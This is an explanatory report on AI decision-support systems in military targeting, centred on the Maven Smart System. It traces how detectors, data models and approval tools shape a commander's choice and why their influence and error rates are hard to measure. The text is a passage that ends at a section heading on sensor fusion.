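# Military AI decision support: how linked systems shape a commander's choice, and why their influence is hard to measure

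## What military decision-support systems do and who decides

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to gather, interpret or rank information for a person who then makes a decision. Armed forces can use such systems for supply, maintenance and war games, but their use in targeting draws the most scrutiny. Targeting is the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each.

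*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. A program of this older kind might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. With machine learning, developers train a model on large amounts of data instead of writing out every rule. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) groups systems by whether they describe what is there, predict what may happen or prescribe a course of action, though many do more than one of these.

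Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concede that the literature has no single clean definition. They offer six functions instead:

- Ingest: the software takes in sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, weather, logistics data and even social media feeds, and keeps a shared store of knowledge current.
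- Generate: it produces information fitted to one person's job. An air defender gets the airborne objects that might pose a threat and the units able to intercept them; an artillery staff officer gets likely threats, an order of priority and suggested units to engage.
- Enable: users build their own displays, reports and sequences of work.
- Automate: the software prepares and sends the messages that carry out a decision. The Maven Smart System, the best-known American example, passes fire orders to artillery units once a human has approved them.
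- Share: it gives other authorised users some or all of the store, filtered by classification and need to know.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with other military systems, so that nobody has to retype a coordinate.

Only the second of these looks like advice, but the others can also change a decision. If a filter holds back a report, for example, the recipient cannot consider it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a decision-support system to perform all six functions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses a wider definition that includes tools that only flag relevant information. A lone image detector could qualify under this definition, but under CSET's it would be one component of a larger system. The wider definition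 is more useful for tracing a decision because a single detector can alter the outcome.

### The contrast with autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. People decide in advance what types of target the weapon may attack, in what area and for how long, and the weapon applies those criteria to particular objects. With a decision-support system, a person makes the decision in each case.

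Blanchard and Bruun draw two further contrasts between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas militaries can use decision-support software at almost any stage, including long before anyone has thought of a particular strike. The systems also differ in how their errors cause harm. An autonomous weapon that classifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore concentrate on limits and off-switches, while safeguards for decision support have to concentrate on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the system's output.

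The same equipment can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is set and used. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun argue that forces are effectively using a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon when an operator passively approves whatever the software recommends. A system's label is therefore weak evidence of who is deciding, and it is more useful to know what the operator could check and whether there was time to check it.

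### The targeting cycle, step by step

The targeting cycle is the repeated military procedure of finding, vetting, approving, striking and assessing targets. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), which sets out US doctrine, divides it into six phases. Following the phases in order is the easiest way to see who does what, although staffs often run several at once or go back to an earlier one.

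The cycle begins with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation. The commander sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and decides who else may validate targets or approve the final list. Software contributes little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun consider its use in forming high-level aims more aspiration than reality, though war-gaming tools may affect those aims indirectly.

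Target development comes next, and software already plays a large part in it. Intelligence analysts study the adversary's forces and facilities as systems (a fuel supply network, for example) and work out which element, if struck, would produce the effect the commander wants. The commanders of the land, air and maritime components then nominate targets, which means they propose objects, places or people for approval as targets. A nomination does not give permission to strike. Targeting officers assemble the nominations into a prioritised list, which the commander or a delegate approves.

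A target on that list will not necessarily be struck. An older US Army manual, *FM 6-20-10*, describes a projected "cut line" that shows which nominated targets will not be struck. The factors that move a target across this line, in either direction, matter as much as those that put it on the list.

Software can help at this stage by picking out objects in imagery, proposing people whose patterns of behaviour resemble those of existing suspects, and ranking the results. Wood and colleagues usefully separate processing intelligence from nominating targets. They note that the same misreading can occur in both, but a nomination leads much more directly to a killing. The technology also varies in sophistication. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, American staffs have recently used Excel and PowerPoint for most of the coordination behind the joint target list for air strikes.

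In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match weapons to targets. The choice depends on both the target and the intended effect. Planners may want to put a building out of use temporarily or permanently, or to destroy its contents and leave it standing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to do this matching reliably and would limit them to gathering facts about available weapons, aircraft and crews. But an American start-up has advertised a chatbot to help choose a munition for destroying a given target, according to Blanchard and Bruun.

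The fourth phase in doctrine is "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment", in which component staffs match the earlier analysis to the forces, sensors and weapons they have. For air operations this is a very large scheduling problem, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose handing it to algorithms like those that parcel companies use to plan deliveries. They found no existing Air Force tool that manages the whole air tasking process.

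In the fifth phase, the units assigned to the strikes plan them in detail and carry them out. Software can track a moving target, recommend an available weapon, and format and transmit orders. The time available for checking depends on when the target appears. A planned air strike notionally takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to execution, and the target list closes 36 hours before the aircraft fly. When a target appears too late for this process, staffs use what doctrine calls dynamic targeting to find, fix, track, target and engage it, usually within the current 24-hour period. An approval can therefore have far less staff work behind it in one case than in another, even when the wording is identical.

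Combat assessment is the last step in the targeting cycle. Analysts judge what the strike did, and software can help them detect damage in imagery or sort through mission reports. Their findings inform the next target list, so a mistaken assessment can lead to a new target nomination.

The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement in any phase where they bear on a target recommendation or decision. Civil affairs staff advise on the protection of civilians and protected sites. The advice of both groups depends on the target description they receive, which several people and programs may already have shaped.

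### Why the chain is a system of systems

The software behind these steps seldom comes from one maker or is managed by one office. Engineers call this a system of systems, meaning a set of systems that work together although each has its own owner, purpose and schedule of change. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) set the standard test for the term, which is that the components must be able to do useful work on their own and must in fact run under their own management. *Systems Of Systems*, a topic page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, summarises later engineering literature that lists five characteristics. There are military examples of all five.

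Maier counts an air-defence network as a system of systems because its parts are operationally independent. A missile battery with its own radar, for example, can keep fighting under rules fixed in advance after it loses contact with the rest of the network. He counts a single missile as an ordinary system because a part such as its motor has no such use apart from the missile.

Managerial independence means that separate organisations buy and run the parts of a linked system. In an air-defence network without a single purchasing or command authority, for example, one organisation may be responsible for the radars and another for the launchers, each with its own budget and engineers.

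The US Air Force has built its daily air orders with the same core software for decades, and in recent years it has added newer digital tools around that software, some of them with AI. These parts change on different dates, so the linked systems used for a strike in March may have changed by the time investigators examine them in June.

Systems are often connected to produce emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that no part has alone. A networked air defence, for example, can use one weapon's sensor to cue another. Emergent behaviour can also be harmful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staff may move a target from the strike list to the no-strike list while colleagues elsewhere keep working from an old spreadsheet. The force may then hit a protected building even though each spreadsheet works as its makers intended.

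Geographic spread is common, as when a joint force draws on analysts at other commands far from the fighting. Maier rejected it as a test, however, because a complex warship can hold an entire integrated air-defence system within one hull.

Independent management is the most important characteristic for tracing a decision. Maier attributed many failures to developers who believed they had more control over how the whole system evolved than they did. An investigator who expected one office to be able to explain every output in the chain would make the same mistake.

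### Authority, influence and responsibility

This report distinguishes between authority, influence and responsibility, which people often use interchangeably. Authority is the power to approve or refuse. Orders confer it and commanders can delegate it, so anyone with access to the orders can usually establish who had it. Influence is how much a decision would have changed if a component's output or a person's contribution had been different or absent. Responsibility is the duty to answer for what happened.

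Influence over a military decision is spread much more widely than the authority to make it. Nadibaidze and colleagues repeat an estimate, from a 2018 article by Merel Ekelhof, that intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. That figure measures work, which is a poor proxy for influence because one mislabelled photograph may affect a decision more than a week of analysis. It does show how little of the process takes place at the moment of approval. Nadibaidze and colleagues also note the influence of software used for purposes remote from the fighting, such as logistics tools, whose advice on moving troops and weapons indirectly affects how a force can later be used. Wood and colleagues point out that the way a recommendation appears can predispose people to accept it, even when the whole decision is theirs.

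An invented case shows how a commander can have sole authority over a decision that others have heavily influenced. A colonel alone can approve strikes in one district and has enough aircraft for three a day. Overnight, an image detector marks forty buildings as possible weapons stores. A model ranks them, and the staff's screen shows the top ten. An analyst discards four of these, and a lawyer objects to one more. The colonel carefully reads the remaining five files and approves three strikes, including one on a warehouse that the model had ranked second.

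Suppose that an engineer, months earlier, had set the model to weight night-time lorry traffic heavily. With half that weight, the warehouse would have ranked fourteenth, too low to appear on the screen, and it would still be standing. Suppose also that any other qualified colonel, given the same five files, would have approved the same three. Then the engineer's setting greatly influenced whether the warehouse was destroyed, and the choice of colonel had almost no influence, even though the colonel had all the authority.

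The colonel had the authority to refuse, and a refusal would have saved the warehouse. That point rests on comparing her approval with a refusal, whereas the case compares her with another officer reading the same files. The right comparison depends on what investigators want to know.

Neither measure by itself determines who is responsible. Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement among states that responsibility rests with humans and cannot be transferred to a machine. They also describe a "many hands" problem, in which a system's behaviour reflects choices by many people at many stages of its life. The colonel must answer for the approval, including for not asking how forty buildings became ten. The engineer may have had no way of knowing that the setting would be used in this district, and whoever brought the model into service there without testing it may bear more responsibility than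 either of them.

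## How the parts are connected: the Maven Smart System

The colonel in the invented case relied on a detector, a ranking model and a screen. The Maven Smart System (MSS), which the US military uses to find targets and order strikes on them, connects many more parts. Enough is public to follow a single target report most of the way through the system. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is a good guide. MSS came out of Project Maven, a wider Pentagon programme, and people often call both Maven. Project Maven also develops software that detects objects in images, and MSS takes in those detections along with many other feeds.

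### From drone video to a common platform

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, beginning with drone video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces had recorded more video than their trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, joined as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, which recruited and managed the programme's software suppliers. Palantir later won a direct contract and became the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software.

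The project then moved from analysing images towards attacking the targets they showed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this change, drawing on interviews and a visit to a development exercise. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and he found willing partners in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice. The change caused friction because it took money that the intelligence community had planned to spend on analysis.

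The corps first tried MSS in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. The corps developed it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

NATO acquired a version of MSS in March 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters that directs forces in one region or for one function) had licences. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opens MSS to all Marine commands, including the reserves, on any network they are authorised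 to use. The previous licence covered selected units on one secret-level network.

User numbers have risen quickly, although the published counts may not measure the same thing. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, claimed 20,000 active users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said on 22 September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It is unclear from his remark whether he was counting everyone with an account or only recent users. The Marine Corps did count recent users, and found about 5,500 in one month in the summer of 2026.

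US Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. That is the newest public figure, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since increased significantly. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) gives "more than 150", based on Palantir's public demonstrations. Neither account defines a source, so one could be a small database or the output of a group of satellites.

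### One record, from the sensor to the gun

Suppose a commercial satellite photographs a valley, and a rocket launcher stands beside a barn in one corner of the image. The launcher is invented, but the steps that follow are in public descriptions of MSS. Those descriptions focus on what each step adds. This section's account of what each step leaves out is mostly an inference from how such software has to work.

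The first component belongs to the private company that operates the satellite. The image comes with a place and a time, but it doesn't show what happened in the valley before or after the satellite passed. People will never view most of the imagery. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures.

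A detector then searches the image. It draws a box around the launcher, labels it and normally gives a confidence score, a number expressing how likely the label is to be right. The record passed on contains only the box, label, score and position. The barn and anyone standing near it appear in the original image but not in this record. A second launcher that the detector missed would have no record.

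Several organisations share responsibility for this step. ECS Federal brought in the private companies that built detectors, and NGA took charge of producing the models under a 2022 arrangement. Feinberg's March 2026 order moved oversight of MSS to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had previously paid for the licences and managed the text-based functions. Public accounts do not make clear whether responsibility for the image detectors also moved.

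Next, the system has to combine the detection with radar tracks, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly troops, all in different formats. It uses a shared data model, also called an ontology, to convert them into common types of object, such as a vehicle or a military unit, each with a fixed set of fields. This makes it possible to link the launcher to a signals report about a rocket unit in the same valley. But information without a matching field tends to get lost. If an analyst suspects that the launcher is a decoy, for example, the record will include that doubt only if the data model has a field for it or the original report stays attached.

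Who owns the data model depends on the layer. Terrill describes the platform as government property that Palantir developed. Under the programme's early contracting approach, however, the supplier kept the rights to its core platform, and the government obtained the rights to the Maven-specific logic on top of it. Both descriptions could be accurate if Terrill means the Maven-specific layer.

The launcher now appears on a map. A yellow outline marks a possible target, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike. This step can add information about the launcher's surroundings and a human check, since an analyst can open the image and confirm or correct the label. It can also hide information. Probasco notes that MSS restricts data and adapts the display to each user's role and clearance, so two officers looking at the same valley may see different maps. CSIS and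 Tom's Hardware both describe the yellow outlines without mentioning a confidence score. If the display omits the score, a detection with 55 per cent confidence looks the same as one with 95 per cent.

If the staff want to strike the launcher, they put it on a board of proposed targets, which Maven's developers call the Target Workbench. There they can approve or reject each target, set its priority, and compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Software proposes and ranks the options. The entry records the priority, the proposed weapon and eventually the approval, but probably not the reasons for them unless someone types those in. The board is part of Palantir's software, but each command sets its own procedure for using it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said in Harper's report that operational staff take the process and "reconstruct" it. Two commands may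 therefore require different checks before approving a target.

MSS sends the approved target and fire order to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, separate software that the Army and Marine Corps use to control their artillery. The message also names a firing unit and follows the format that the unit's computers require. The crew needs to know where the target is, what it is and how to attack it. They probably do not receive the image, the confidence score or the report that first linked the launcher to a rocket unit. After the strike, analysts can store their damage assessment in MSS alongside the target.

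Much of this loss is sensible, since a gun crew does not need a signals report. But it becomes a problem if someone later wants to trace the fire order back to the image and the exact detector that labelled it. The public descriptions do not establish whether MSS keeps that link for every target.

Ukraine's Delta is similar to MSS in overall design but has very different origins. It grew out of work by Aerorozvidka, a volunteer drone-reconnaissance group, and the defence ministry later took it on. Its shared digital map shows troops reports from drones, satellites and people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count both Delta and MSS as AI decision-support systems but stress that such systems differ substantially. Any shared map of this kind needs a common data format and rules about who may see what, so similar losses are likely as reports pass between Delta's parts. Unlike Delta, MSS uses Palantir's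 platform and links to American artillery software.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Advocates of MSS often claim that it allows 20 people to do what once took 2,000. The claim goes back to Probasco, who wrote that the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a team that dealt with targets too urgent for the normal planning cycle. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She gives no footnote for either number and does not say how anyone measured performance. Sources also differ on the date, with Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco placing the 20-person result in 2022 and CSIS attributing it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

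The comparison is between an exercise, in which the corps fired at practice targets, and a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, the 2003 team concentrated on Scud missiles and other high-priority mobile targets, and Iraqi forces parked some of the Scuds in trailers between houses on residential streets. The two tasks would be difficult to score on one scale, even with a published measure.

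It is also unclear who the 2,000 were. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes a cell that worked with the other planners in its air operations centre before any attack could go ahead. Probasco's figure may include supporting staff of this kind, since she uses the word "benefitted". If so, a fair count for the corps should also include the people who supported its 20. Company engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, and other people had labelled the millions of images used to train the detectors.

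Much besides AI had changed over those two decades. MSS gave the Army's fire-support staff easy access to satellite data, which they had lacked, and replaced a manual approval process with a digital one. The corps had also practiced, running regular exercises timed to a 90-day software cycle and revising its procedures as it went.

In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that before these technologies his people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and 97 per cent on getting the data together. He was speaking loosely, and about analysts rather than a whole targeting cell. But if those proportions held for the cell, software that did all the data gathering would reduce the work of 2,000 people to that of 60, even without any automated detection.

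The Army could isolate the effect of AI by giving two similar teams the same feeds, maps and approval tools, and turning on the detectors for only one. MSS appears to allow this, because Probasco found that operators disabled algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. Neither she nor CSIS reports such a trial.

The 20-person result is still decent evidence that a small, practised team with the whole system can run a process that used to need far more people. Probasco had unusually good access because the corps shared data and let her colleagues attend training events. But the study was part of a formal collaboration with the corps, so it was not fully independent. It also provides little evidence about the quality of the decisions. Army leaders hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds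 of one person's time for each decision.

According to Harper, Stanley credits Maven with helping the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. That rate also depends on the number of available aircraft and weapons and on any target list drawn up before the war, so the total alone doesn't show how much Maven contributed.

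### The chain on a given day

To reconstruct how the launcher in the invented example came under fire, an investigator would need to know the state of every component at the time, including which version of the detector was running, which feeds were working, which links the data model had made, what information the officer was not cleared to see, and which rules sorted the board. Probably no single organisation holds all this information. That is an inference from how the programme works, as the public accounts of MSS do not state it, but the evidence for it is fairly strong.

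The first difficulty is the number of suppliers. Probasco confirmed that 21 companies had taken part in developing MSS, and some of her interviewees put the figure as high as 70. ECS Federal added and dropped companies as the work went on. At various times the programme had several suppliers build detectors for the same task to compare their approaches. The date of a strike would therefore not be enough to identify which detector was used.

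Separate update dates add to the problem. If a chain has ten components with different owners, and each owner issues an update every 90 days on a date they choose, something in the chain changes every nine days on average. An owner with perfect records of their own updates may still not know which versions of the other nine components were running. The real schedule is less regular, because the 90-day cycle applied to the development of MSS with the corps, while satellites and artillery software follow separate timetables. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026 also put the system's language model, Claude, in line for replacement.

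Some changes come from users, and a supplier's list of software releases might show none of them. When the weather changed and a detector's performance fell, soldiers in the corps worked with the developers to adjust it. Other operators turned algorithms off, and commands can rearrange their own approval steps.

Responsibility for Maven has also moved within the Pentagon. The project began under the intelligence under-secretary, and in 2022 the Pentagon divided it between NGA and the CDAO. Feinberg's 2026 order gave the CDAO sole oversight of MSS and made the Army responsible for managing the contracts. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America. Each change makes it harder to know whom to ask for records, even if no records are lost. The Pentagon's inspector general praised the programme's contract management in 2022 and recommended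 that it document its processes more formally.

MSS has plausibly made it easier to trace how targets are handled. Stanley says that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and copying by hand tends to leave a poor record. By September 2026 he was saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). A single platform can record who opened, changed or approved a target, and MSS may well do so. Outsiders cannot check, because details of a system in active use are mostly secret.

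Even complete logs from the platform would cover only what happened inside it. They would not record why a satellite photographed one valley rather than another, what images a supplier used to train its detector, or what the artillery software did with the order. An investigator would have to get records of these from their separate owners and match them by time.

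## How computer vision turns images into candidate targets

The launcher beside the barn became a possible target because a detector drew a box around it. Detectors are part of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets pictures and video.

### Training and running a detector

Developers start with images in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labelled each box with a class, such as "tank" or "launcher". This work is slow and expensive. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* links to a report that the agency planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling, probably over several years.

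During training, the model outputs boxes and classes for an image, and a program measures how far they are from the human labels. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many images. Developers hold back some labelled images to test the finished model. A model has trouble learning a distinction that the labels lack, so if the labellers put crane lorries and launchers in the same class, the model will give both the same label.

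In a step called inference, the trained model analyzes new images and produces many candidate boxes, often several around the same object, each with a class and a confidence score. Software removes the near-duplicates and discards every box that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a box around a launcher appears on the map as an alert if it scores 0.51 but not if it scores 0.49.

Military objects are hard to find partly because they are small in the image. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Frank Whitworth, who headed NGA in 2025, compared the task with that of airport passport cameras. A traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view, whereas the objects NGA looks for fill about 0.02 per cent, and their owners are often hiding them. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, 0.02 per cent is a square about 14 pixels wide.

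Even a correct detection is only a candidate target, because a detector can correctly label a lorry without identifying who is driving it or what it carries. The May 2026 SpaceNews report *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* notes that algorithms are still limited in their ability to interpret context as human analysts do. Establishing that the lorry is a military object takes an analyst or other reports, and usually both.

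### Precision, recall and calibration

Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its launcher alerts that really are launchers:

- Recall = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + missed launchers)
- Precision = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of detections scored 0.7 are correct. An experimental US Air Force targeting tool was badly calibrated. According to Military Times, it was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021 while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the results, blamed the errors on the wrong training data.

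Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alerts if its targets are rare. Suppose a district contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are rocket launchers. A detector flags 45 of the launchers (90 per cent) and misses five. It also wrongly flags 199 of the other 9,950 vehicles (2 per cent). Only 45 of its 244 alerts are correct, so its precision is about 18 per cent.

Overall accuracy hides this problem. The detector classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, or 98 per cent. But a detector that never flagged anything would classify 9,950 correctly, or 99.5 per cent.

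A detector's precision also depends on where it is used. If the supplier tested the same detector on 5,000 launchers and 5,000 other vehicles, it would produce 4,500 true alerts and 100 false ones, a precision of 98 per cent. The supplier could honestly report that figure, but staff in the district would still find that more than four in five alerts were false. For the same reason, confidence scores calibrated on the supplier's test would be far too high in the district.

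### Moving the threshold

The table below adds a stricter and a looser threshold to the example. The added error rates are invented, and the last column is based on an assumed two minutes of analyst time per alert.

| Threshold | Launchers found | False alerts | Launchers missed | Precision | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 20 | 75% | 1 h 20 min |
| Middle | 45 | 199 | 5 | 18% | 8 h 8 min |
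| Loose | 49 | 995 | 1 | 5% | 34 h 48 min |

As the setting loosens, each additional launcher found brings more false alerts. Going from strict to middle finds 15 more launchers and adds 189 false alerts, or about 13 per additional launcher. Going from middle to loose finds only four more and adds 796 false alerts, or 199 per additional launcher.

The best setting depends on how many alerts the staff can check. One analyst working for eight hours would get through 240 of the 1,044 alerts at the loose setting. If he checked them in no particular order, he would find about 11 launchers, fewer than he would find in an hour and twenty minutes at the strict setting. Sorting the alerts by score would help a great deal, but the time available would then set an unplanned threshold.

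Real workloads are much larger. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth refers to the millions of "detectors" (presumably detections) that NGA gets each day. Reviewing one million of them at a minute each would take about 2,100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Whitworth says NGA uses AI to help sift through the detections, so a detection may well have to pass a second program before any person sees it.

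The two errors also have different consequences. A false alert that survives every later check may lead the force to strike a farmer's lorry, while a missed launcher may fire on the force's own troops. A commander might reasonably want a loose threshold when launchers are firing and plenty of analysts are available to check alerts, and a stricter one when neither is true. Setting the threshold is therefore a judgement about military risk, even if it looks like an engineering detail.

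### New terrain, weather, camouflage and sensors

A detector's error rates come from tests on particular images, and even small changes in the images can alter them. Jack Shanahan, the general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, said a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or animals that had not appeared in earlier videos, according to UAS Vision. He considered it important to refine the algorithm in the first five days of a real deployment.

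The war in Ukraine was a harder test. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson says that when US forces set up a targeting cell to support Ukraine in early 2022, their models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. The team gathered more satellite images, asked its suppliers for better algorithms and had models retrained overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The retrained models began to find things. The episode shows that developers can sometimes repair a detector quickly, but it helped that the column gave them many examples to train on.

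Camouflage is a harder problem because the adversary can change it in response to the detector. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His figure is one manufacturer's rough estimate for drones at the front, so it is weak evidence about satellite imagery.

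Changing the sensor can matter as much as changing the scene. A tank looks very different from directly above than from a low-flying drone. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but a radar image of the same tank looks nothing like a photograph, and a model trained on photographs cannot simply take that image as input. According to Manson, the Pentagon tried to adapt Maven algorithms built for satellite imagery to run on drones and recognise Chinese destroyers. The algorithms sometimes succeeded, but the effort was disappointing overall. She attributes this partly to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many types of drone, so the case is only weak evidence about the effect of changing sensors.

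Staff may not notice when a detector gets worse. Suppose snow cuts recall in the example district from 90 to 30 per cent and leaves the number of false alerts unchanged. The detector now finds 15 launchers and misses 35. Total alerts fall only from 244 to 214, and staff could easily take the drop to mean there was slightly less activity that day.

### Where the 60 per cent figure comes from

The most widely repeated figure for Maven, that it identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, comes from a Bloomberg article by Manson published on 28 February 2024. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of the article, human analysts at the XVIII Airborne Corps could identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so 60 per cent of the time, or 30 per cent on a cloudy or snowy day.

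In March 2026, soon after the strike on the school in Minab, Military Times broadened the claim, writing that Maven "can correctly identify objects at roughly 60% accuracy overall" and attributing this to Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report. The original result was about tanks, not objects in general, and was at least two years old when Military Times reported it in the present tense.

Even the original figure is hard to interpret. "Identify a tank 60 per cent of the time" sounds like recall, the share of actual tanks that the system found. Recall is hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that labelled every vehicle a tank would score 100 per cent. The summary also omits which model the corps tested, when, and on what images. If Maven and the analysts were tested on the same images, the comparison suggests that Maven was clearly worse than people at this task and that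 the people missed about one tank in six.

By May 2024, less than three months after the article, Whitworth was claiming that NGA's models matched or exceeded human accuracy in detection, classification and tracking. NGA makes a similar claim on its web page, without giving numbers. This need not contradict Bloomberg, since NGA may have been describing newer models or easier images. But without the test conditions or the false-alarm rate, outsiders can't tell whether the claim holds in snow.

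The figures Whitworth gave in 2025 were about speed, which can improve without any gain in a detector's accuracy. He told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay before detections become available, had improved by 80 per cent in a year. Breaking Defense (2025) also reported him as saying that one targeting cell had cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes in an exercise.

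NGA began a pilot scheme to accredit models in September 2024, and by May 2026 it was inviting companies to submit theirs to a 90-day process. NGA (2024) defines accreditation as an evaluation of the methods and robustness of a programme's model development and testing. This is useful, but it is different from measuring how often a model is right in a specific place and time. The inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA have also examined how effectively the agency integrated and fielded Maven. Their final report, the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, and its single recommendation are classified.

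The 60 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to current detectors. Developers have had more than two years to retrain them, and accuracy has very likely improved. A general claim of human-level performance does not establish how much accuracy has improved in snow or under camouflage.

### Objects that never produced an alert

If the system keeps records of its alerts, an investigator can find the bounding box, the confidence score and the name of the analyst who accepted the alert, and can ask whether that analyst should have noticed that a supposed launcher was a crane. When the system misses an object, there is no such record, and no decision to review, because nobody knew there was one to make.

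US Central Command's assurances about human checking apply mainly to alerts, the objects that the software flags. Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes on 2 February 2024, and that the command was looking for "an awful lot" of rocket launchers. In The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, she says that a human checks every step involving AI and that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That is plausible for a false alert, since an analyst can open the image and see that the supposed launcher is a crane. But if the software misses a launcher and raises no alert, an analyst who checks only alerts will not open the image.

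Missed objects can also make a correct alert more dangerous. Suppose the detector labels the launcher beside the barn but misses a family standing a few metres away. If the staff work from the labels, they will see a launcher with nobody near it. The log will record a correct alert and a human approval, and both will look sound.

How much influence the detector had in such a case depends on what it is compared with. Without a detector, the missed launcher would probably have gone unseen anyway, because people never view most imagery. Human screeners also miss things in the imagery they do view. Manson says that in Afghanistan the algorithms began to pick up people whom the screeners had not seen in the video. The miss may therefore have made no difference compared with having no detector. But if the launcher had scored 0.49, a slightly lower threshold would have flagged it, which might have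 changed the commander's decision.

An investigator who already knows where to look can retrieve the stored image and run the same version of the model on it again. This works for a launcher that later fired on someone, but most missed objects never come to anyone's attention. Otherwise, people have to search a random sample of what the detector did not flag, which takes an enormous amount of work when the objects are rare. In the example district, 9,756 vehicles produced no alert, and five of them were launchers. A random check of 1,000 of those vehicles would more often than not find none of the five.

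## How reports from different sensors are merged

Another sensor may detect a launcher that the image detector missed, for example by picking up its crew's radio signals. Fusion means merging reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. It is a major reason for linking the systems, since a radio intercept with a vague location and an image with an uncertain label can be much more useful together than either is alone. How much more useful depends on whether the reports are independent, which the merged record may not show.

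### The stages of fusion

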